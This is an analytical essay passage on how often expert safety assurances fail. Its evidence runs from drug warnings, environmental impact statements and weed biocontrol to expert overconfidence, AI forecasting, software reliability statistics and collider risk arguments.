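The Canadian figures are from *How safe are new drugs?*, and the cancer figures are from Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. The 69 percent is not directly comparable with Downing's 32 percent, because Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary new warnings on the label, which 33 of the 52 drugs received. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, four were the subject of a safety communication and two were withdrawn.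 So at most 12 of the 52, or 23 percent, had an event of the kind Downing and colleagues counted, though some of these drugs had been on sale for only about four years.

The rate of problems found also depends partly on how carefully someone looks for them. The FDA required follow-up studies that included safety analysis for 13 cancer drugs, and 12 of them later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Those 13 drugs may have been riskier to begin with.

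Counts of withdrawn drugs alone are much less useful. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers cases from around the world, and Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, list 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. But in 88 of those 166 cases the manufacturer stopped selling the drug, often because it was no longer profitable, and one maker gave up an anaesthetic because American prisons were using it in executions. The main problem, as Rawson (2016) argues in *Drug safety*, is that withdrawals mean little without the number of approvals. He reports that the withdrawal rate has stayed at around 2 percent since the 1960s in developed countries where researchers have worked it out.

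### Environmental impact statements

In many countries, before officials decide whether to allow a mine, port or power station, its developer must publish an environmental impact statement predicting how the project will affect its surroundings. In 1991 the ecologist Ralf Buckley published the first national audit of such predictions in Australia. He compared them with later monitoring results and found that their average accuracy was 44 percent.

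Buckley scored how close each prediction came to the actual impact, so his result does not mean that 56 percent of the predictions were false. For example, an aluminium smelter that was predicted to need 1,500 construction workers needed as many as 2,500, so the prediction counted as 60 percent accurate. More worryingly, predictions were less accurate when the impact turned out worse than predicted, averaging 33 percent against 53 percent for the rest. An accuracy of 33 percent in those cases means that the actual impact was about three times the predicted one.

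It is less clear what these figures cover. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements. But Australian developers produced up to 1,000 statements between 1974 and 1982, and only about 3 percent of them, or some thirty, had adequate monitoring data, so 181 may be the number of predictions rather than statements. The projects with good data were mostly large and controversial, and it is unknown whether the predictions for the other 97 percent were better or worse.

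A British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, covers 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check 488 of these, and they judged 383, nearly four in five, to be accurate or nearly so. This is a better result than Australia's, probably in part because "nearly accurate" is a more lenient standard than a ratio. The auditors could not check the other 377 predictions, so the accurate share of all 865 could be anywhere from 44 percent, if all of those were wrong, to 88 percent, if all were right.

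Neither audit gives a failure rate for assurances, because predictions that overestimated the damage also counted as inaccurate. At most about a fifth of the British predictions that the auditors could check were therefore falsely reassuring.

### Insects released against weeds

Since the 1860s, governments have brought in insects, and occasionally mites or fungi, to attack invasive plants. The assurance is that the imported species, known as an agent, will attack the weed and do no serious harm to anything else. Researchers now test this before release by offering the agent a range of other plants. A mistake is serious because nobody can remove an insect once it has settled in and spread.

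This is the best of the sets because specialists keep a world catalogue of every known deliberate release, whatever the outcome. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) counted 512 agents released up to May 2012 and graded each agent's worst recorded effect on plants other than its target weed.

| Worst recorded effect | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
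| None | 469 | 91.6% |
| Minimal (occasional feeding) | 33 | 6.4% |
| Minor (damage from which the plants recover) | 6 | 1.2% |
| Moderate to massive (whole plant populations suffer) | 4 | 0.8% |

*How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) used a wider definition of harm and found that 60 of 457 agents (13.1 percent) had attacked some other plant that people valued. The share of releases with such an attack fell from 14.8 percent before 1961 to 5.3 percent between 1991 and 2008, as testing became stricter. Of the 132 cases of attack, 70 were predictable from information available before release, 58 involved plants that nobody had tested, and only four involved plants that researchers had tested and wrongly cleared.

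Those four mistakes had fairly ordinary causes. In New Zealand, researchers had tested one population of a moth and then released a mixture of two populations. In another case, a beetle fed on sunflowers because pollen from its usual food plant had landed on them. None of the four mistakes significantly harmed the plants concerned.

As with CFCs, the agents that caused serious damage had been tested mainly for other hazards. Before the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus* was released in North America in the late 1960s, researchers tested it to make sure it would spare crops, and it has spared them. But they tested only one native American thistle, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. The weevil now eats the seeds of several native thistles, including one officially listed as threatened.

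Caribbean islands introduced the cactus moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* in 1957 to control local prickly pears. It later reached Florida, on its own or in a shipment of nursery plants, and did its worst damage in the United States, which had never released it. It now threatens one of the rarest cacti in North America, and dozens of other native cactus species may be at risk as it spreads west. Hinz and colleagues think the islands should have foreseen this. One agent out of several hundred may therefore account for much of the total harm, which a failure rate of 0.8 percent does not reflect.

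The rate may be too low. Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most programmes did little to follow up their releases, so "none" in the table means only that nobody has recorded an effect. They think it unlikely that serious damage has escaped notice in many cases. That seems right for a conspicuous cactus, but less so for an obscure wildflower in a country with few botanists. *Non-destructive environmental safety assessment of threatened and endangered plants* cites a recent review's argument that more attacks may have gone undetected or unreported. Harm from recent releases has also had less time to appear. Ecologists documented the thistle weevil's effect on native thistle populations only in the 1990s, more than twenty years after its release.

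Most of the people who compiled these counts work in biological control themselves, and outsiders have been harsher. Kayri Havens and colleagues concluded in 2019 that the method's benefits were uncertain and its risks "demonstrable", and that governments should use it less. Hinz, Bourchier and colleagues (2019) objected in *Comment on Havens and colleagues (2019)* that all the harmful examples came from early programmes, which modern rules would not allow. The fall in attacks over time supports their objection. Even if serious harm were five times as common as recorded, about 96 percent of the agents would still have caused none.

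The results also look better because both surveys cover only the biological control of weeds. They exclude cane toads, the most notorious failure of biological control, which Queensland released in 1935 to eat beetles.

Stricter testing can also keep out useful insects. In *Successes We May Not Have Had*, Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues re-examined five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States. Tests before release had generally predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it. They compared the five with insects that regulators had recently rejected, and concluded that none of the five would be likely to win approval today.

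## Experiments on expert confidence and conflicts of interest

Surveys of approvals and warnings count mistakes without explaining them. An expert can give a wrong assurance because they are too sure of an honest estimate, or because their judgment is biased towards the answer that suits them. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) call the first fault overprecision and distinguish it from other kinds of overconfidence, such as overestimating your own test score.

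Overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow, does not by itself show a bias towards reassurance. If engineers at 50 plants each give a range that should have a 90 percent chance of containing next year's number of leaks, about five of the ranges should miss. If 20 miss, with the real number above the range in ten cases and below it in ten, the engineers are overconfident but not biased towards reassurance. If the real number is above the range in 18 of those 20 cases, they probably are biased, and telling them to widen their ranges would only partly correct the error.

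### Ranges that are too narrow

The best-known test of this kind on engineers is *Reliability of Embankment Performance Predictions*, by Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976). Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which a test embankment on soft clay would collapse. Each also gave a range with a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been

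0.5⁷ = 1 in 128

But the errors were probably not independent, because all seven engineers were judging the same embankment and one odd property of the clay could have misled them all. The result shows that eminent engineers can all be wrong at once, but it is much weaker evidence about how often engineers are wrong in general.

In physics, where the record is longer, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared published values of constants such as the speed of light with the best modern values, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated margin. Several measurements from the preceding decade had agreed on a figure that was too low, which must have made it look more reliable than it was.

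Laboratory experiments on judgment also find overconfidence. When people gave ranges that should have missed the true value only 2 percent of the time, the ranges typically missed it 5 to 50 percent of the time, according to CCSP (2008), a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program.

Bailey (*Not Normal*, 2017) repeated the exercise on 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity and counted how often they differed by more than five times their combined standard uncertainty. If the errors followed a normal distribution, this would happen in fewer than one in a million pairs.

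| Field | Pairs that disagreed by more than five standard uncertainties |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% |

The last row is the most useful for separating overconfidence from motive. In those comparisons, several laboratories measured the same thing, such as the age of an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. They had no reason to favour a high or low figure, but still understated their uncertainty badly. For physical constants, the stated margins of error would have to be nearly four times as wide to cover 95 percent of the disagreements.

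Health experts also gave forecast ranges that were too narrow. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians to predict four figures for the end of that year, each with a 75 percent range (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). On average, the experts' ranges contained 1.8 of the four outcomes, compared with the three expected from well-calibrated experts.

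| Outcome by the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Actual or best estimate | Experts whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.55 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% |

The experts greatly underestimated British deaths, but their estimate of the virus's worldwide fatality rate was more than double the actual rate. Published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were often too pessimistic. Recchia and colleagues cite a review in which four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. These results give little evidence of a general bias towards reassurance.

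The experts still did much better than the public. Even laypeople who scored well on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7 outcomes out of four. But experts' ranges do not always contain the truth more often than other people's. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, a 2008 comparison of experts and novices, the experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they contained it no more often. Both groups had expected the experts to be much less overconfident. A listener may therefore be right to prefer an expert's best guess even if the margin around it is too narrow to trust.

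Most of these experiments tested a single group on a few questions. In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) used a far broader sample of roughly 5,000 ranges that experts on formal panels had given with 90 percent confidence, and for which the true values were known by then. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions, so no single correction, such as doubling every range, would suit all experts. In a related analysis, *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, Lin and Wang (2008) found that overconfidence varied less between experts than between questions. If that holds widely, overconfidence depends more on what is being predicted than on which expert is predicting it.

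### Judging for a client

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested how having something to gain affects judgment. Participants played auditors working for either the buyer or the seller of a company, and their estimates of its value shifted towards the side that employed them. Their private judgments shifted too, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their own biased figures.

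Role-play leaves out many of the pressures on real auditors, who have a reputation to lose, which should encourage honesty, but also a client to keep. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that real professionals' judgment becomes biased in the same way, often without their realizing how much.

*An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* found that people playing auditors also favoured their own interests, but the bias disappeared when they belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to serve the group's goals. This is some evidence against an earlier claim that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to be objective while clients hire them. It is reassuring only if the group's goal is accuracy, since colleagues who mainly want to keep the client could presumably push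 auditors towards bias.

The largest body of evidence on conflicts of interest comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane review, pooled papers that had compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 of the other studies favoured the product, about 64 in 100 of the company-funded ones would.

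Part of that gap could arise because companies mainly fund trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. But choosing better products would not explain why the conclusions of company-funded studies agreed less often with the studies' own results. Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the gap either. A trial can pass all of them and still favor a new drug by comparing it with a weak rival or measuring the outcome on which the drug does best.

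Whether sponsored studies also report less harm is more relevant to assurances of safety. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers on that, and the pooled result was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. The review is therefore good evidence that sponsorship affects claims of benefit, but it tells us very little about claims of safety.

Bias of this sort is different from concealment. The chemical makers who withheld studies of PFAS knew what the studies contained, so unconscious bias isn't needed to explain their silence. The Shuttle estimates are harder to explain. NASA's managers put the risk a thousand times lower than its engineers did. The managers had a schedule to defend, but they were also further from the hardware. Either could explain their low estimate, and nobody ran an experiment to determine which did.

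### Predicting AI progress

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions, out of 172, that were known by September 2025. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred.

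| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These group figures give Brier scores of 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. Someone who had said 50 percent each time would have scored 0.25. That comparison is a bit unfair because nobody knew beforehand that these four events would all happen, and because all four depended on the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, which makes the errors closer to one large mistake than to four.

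The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $3.50 and $4.50. The participants therefore did not consistently underestimate new technology. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individually neither did better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

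The institute also surveys a separate panel about AI, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round. One question used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in a human expert's working time, that the best model completes 80 percent of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

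The panel expected an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their figure is for tasks that models complete half the time, and they used new, harder tasks, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. But the panel seems to have expected progress at roughly half the actual speed.

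The panel had been revising its views in the right direction. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. Assuming artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, though it is too early to score either forecast. The definition was demanding, requiring an affordable system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation.

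Other forecasts missed by more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem, about the equations that describe fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

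Todd found that the people who had overestimated the pace of progress were mostly company leaders, and they overestimated it only slightly. What they said would take six months took between six and eighteen. Their errors were in the direction of their obvious commercial interest in predicting fast progress. They were still more accurate than most people with no such interest, who were overconfident in the other direction. Knowing a speaker's stake suggests which way to adjust a prediction, but does not show whether the speaker is less accurate than everyone else.

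These were forecasts of AI's capabilities, not assurances that it would be safe. They matter to such assurances because a safeguard designed for systems expected in five years may be needed in two.

### Why feedback is hard to get

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. They give probabilities every day and find out within a day or two whether it rained. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that some would still rather leave the numbers out. A forecaster who does so can't learn whether they were overconfident.

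Fast feedback also seems to improve AI forecasts, but only partly. Todd says his own forecasts became more accurate after he corrected two mistakes at the end of 2025, one of which was doubting that a recent speed-up would last. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes software forecasts from 14 January that already looked much too conservative the following month. The forecaster had since joined METR.

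Analysts can measure experts' accuracy even when the experts cannot learn from their own results. Cooke and Goossens (2008) review one method for doing this, the classical model, in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*. Experts first answer test questions from their field, giving a range for each. The analysts know the answers or soon will. They then give more weight on the real question to experts whose ranges were narrow but still contained the truth about as often as they should.

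Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weighting on 33 newer panels. They set the weights using some of the test questions and checked the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 panels, on a score that rewards both accuracy and narrow ranges. Most of the gain came from narrower ranges, and calibration was slightly worse. That result is more useful to someone planning a budget than to someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad surprise. It also fits Lin and Wang's finding, from which they concluded that choosing experts by test questions may not help much.

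Changing the question can help too. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), a discussion on a statistics blog, includes the view that no mathematical correction will work consistently but that some psychological methods might help a lot. One is to show people a range and ask how likely it is to contain the answer, instead of having them choose the range. Another is to make them spread their probability over every possible outcome, including those they would otherwise ignore.

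With a first-of-a-kind technology, most of this is unavailable. There are few past results to learn from, and the important ones may take years to arrive. High confidence is also very slow to check. An engineer who claims to be 99 percent sure each time, but is right only 95 percent of the time, would get through 20 assurances without a single failure more than a third of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

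Few people ever give 20 assurances about comparable new technologies.

Analysts can still test experts on nearby questions, such as how existing systems will perform next year, but it is hard to know whether skill at those questions carries over to longer-term ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did well on the short-run questions held much the same views about the risk of human extinction by 2100 as those who did badly. Their accuracy so far is therefore little help in deciding whether to trust the worried or the unworried participants.

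## What testing and theory can establish about rare failures

Even an honest, careful expert with no conflict of interest can give an assurance that the evidence doesn't support. This often happens when the claimed failure rate is so low that nobody could have run enough trials to check it.

### No failures in n trials

Suppose engineers test a device n times and it never fails. If its true chance of failing is p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have produced a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is therefore the one for which

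(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Doctors call this 95 percent upper limit the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above 3 percent. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. A trial of 1,000 patients can miss a side effect that harms 1 in 333, which helps explain why many drugs get new warnings after approval.

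To support a claim that something fails once in a million trials, testers need

3 / 0.000001 = 3,000,000 trials

without a failure. If it fails once along the way, they need about 4.7 million. After 1,000 clean trials the upper limit is still 3,000 times the claimed rate. The device may really be as good as its makers think, but they can't know that from the tests.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble later use. Tankers made 8,700 safe passages through Prince William Sound before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, which gives an upper limit of about 1 in 2,900 on the risk per passage. By 1989 even that limit was too low, because many of the safe passages dated from when crews still slowed down for ice.

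How much a run of passed tests shows also depends on whether failures are independent. Software failures can cluster, because one awkward situation may produce a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with a probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. A program that fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row if its failures are independent. If each failure has a 90 percent chance of being immediately followed by another, their formula puts that chance at 74 percent.

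### Software that nobody can test for long enough

People usually know something about a product before they test it, and the rule of three ignores that knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include it in the calculation, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how much prior knowledge could help validate software on which lives depend.

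"Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) starts with an observer who knows nothing in advance about a program's reliability. If the program has run for some number of hours without failing, this observer should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. Even odds of a billion more failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million failure-free hours must already believe the program is roughly that reliable before the test starts.

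Littlewood and Strigini then looked for something that could justify so strong a belief, and found that each candidate fell short:

- **A good record for the method.** If a way of writing software has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes that is about 95 percent.
- **Finding and fixing faults.** In one system, testers had to run the program nearly 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.6 times longer. The common faults turn up early. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.
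- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a program matches a formal description, but the description may be wrong about the world.

Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but they thought it would still leave a large gap. Even if engineers built a program that reliable, they wouldn't know it until the program had been used a great deal.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait is only 1.3 years.

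According to *Design for validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that it could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Butler and Finelli warned that without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Two decades later, nobody had traced a passenger airliner crash to a software error, so for airliners the warning was largely a false alarm. The regulators' confidence turned out to be justified, although they lacked the evidence to support it when they certified these aircraft. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, it would take 60 years without a failure to support a rate of one failure per billion hours.

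Other engineers have read these results as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software, often 1 failure in 10,000 uses. Littlewood and Strigini later rejected that reading of their work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. Faster computers also make it practical to run millions of simulated tests, but someone then has to be sure that the simulator is realistic and that the program checking the results is correct. Reliability requirements have meanwhile become stricter. The shutdown software for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million uses, and its equivalent for a later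 British design no more than once in a billion.

A newer method estimates the chance of a kind of failure that testers haven't seen yet. It builds on the statistician I. J. Good's 1953 idea that if many kinds of failure have turned up exactly once, there are probably more to come. If 10,000 test sessions reveal 30 such kinds, the chance that the next session brings a new one is roughly 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this estimate into an upper limit that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing once the limit is low enough. Like the rule of three, the method works for ordinary use that the tests represent well, but not for an attacker hunting for a new failure, who doesn't behave like a random user.

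### Programs that fail together

Redundancy seems to offer a way around all this testing. Three teams write the same program separately, the computer runs all three, and the majority answer wins. If each program fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × 0.000001² = 3 in a trillion

Testers could never confirm that figure directly, but they could perhaps confirm the one-in-a-million rate for each program and multiply.

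Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether the failure rates of separately written programs can be multiplied to get the chance that they fail together. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to fire at an incoming missile. Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9 percent of a million random inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

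The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

Knight and Leveson tested short programs written by students, and said the result might not extend to other software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI systems and found 429 joint failures, against 115 expected. Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but a typical group would have had fewer than one if the failures had been independent. Redundancy is therefore worth having, but multiplying the failure rates of individual programs overstates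 its benefit.

The two teams disagree about what caused the shared faults. Knight and Leveson did not think any of them came from unclear instructions, while Ron and colleagues trace most of theirs to difficult or ambiguous parts of the same instructions. If Ron and colleagues are right, clearer instructions would prevent some of these faults.

No experiment can justify multiplying the failure rates of very reliable programs to estimate how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the failures were independent, they would overstate the system's safety by a factor of about 300.

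### When the argument itself may be wrong

Physicists sometimes use theory to derive probabilities much smaller than any test could support. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

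Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The last two factors describe model error. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the calculation is flawed, and a flawed calculation would leave 1 chance in 1,000 of catastrophe:

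10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

Almost all of the total risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Replacing a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹ with one of 10⁻⁴⁰ would barely change the total, so beyond a certain point, safety improves by checking the argument or finding a separate one rather than by calculating a smaller risk.

Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite the Castle Bravo test, where the bomb's designers overlooked a lithium-7 reaction that supplied much of its energy. The planners' misunderstanding of the cloud is a better example, because the safety plan had allowed for the yield.

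Ord and colleagues also discuss an earlier argument about collider safety that turned out to be flawed. In 1999 physicists assessed whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York could make "strangelets", hypothetical specks of matter that might convert everything they touched. Cosmic rays constantly produce similar collisions and have not destroyed the stars, so the physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent, far above the risk they had calculated.

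In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our own survival is weak evidence that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because nobody can observe a planet's destruction from that planet. To fix the argument, they used the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their new upper limit on the risk was 1 in a trillion a year.

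For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, in a world of 6.5 billion people, the risk has to stay below

1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 in 10 million

"Probing the Improbable", a paper on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, calculates that if there is 1 chance in 10,000 that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be acceptable. The paper calls it overly bold to assume the chance is that low without further argument, and concludes that the collider's safety report should not be the final word.

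A flaw in a proof of safety rarely makes the feared event likely, and repairing the strangelet argument lowered the estimated risk. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano's argument that the LHC was safe also had three parts, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they were stable and neutral, the dangerous kinds would have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. All three parts would have to be wrong for the argument to fail, but they share some physics, so they may be less independent than they look.

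In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon judged this practically impossible. In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. But they also wrote that more work was desirable because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. By then the United States had exploded five bombs. The report stayed secret for decades, so the public could not weigh the assurance at the time.

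Both assurances held. Countries have since exploded about 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, one of them some 2,000 times as powerful as the first, and the LHC has been colliding protons since November 2009. But two successes are weak evidence that such assurances are reliable. Even if three-quarters of them failed, two in a row would hold 6 percent of the time. And if either had failed, nobody would have survived to record it, so survivors will always find that assurances about the end of the world have held, however unreliable they are. Evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, such as the old stars and later measurements of how nitrogen behaves, is a better reason for confidence.

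### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Calculations of this kind leave out the people who run a technology. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. He called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, even if they are rare. Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, like the stock and futures markets in October 1987, so trouble spreads fast. Sooner or later, a few small failures will combine to cause a serious accident.

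Extra safety devices can make this worse by adding parts. In 1966 a piece of metal that designers had added as a safety measure came loose at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, and some fuel melted. Perrow also thought that managers of these systems face contradictory demands, because complexity requires giving operators freedom to improvise while tight coupling requires strict central control.

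Perrow didn't say how often normal accidents should happen, so a long safe period doesn't refute him. A fair test would have people grade many systems for complexity and coupling before any accident, then follow them all. If the complex, tightly coupled systems had no more accidents from combined small failures than the rest, he would be wrong. His theory also covers less than its reputation suggests, since he blamed *Challenger* and the *Exxon Valdez* on ordinary bad management and didn't count them as normal accidents.

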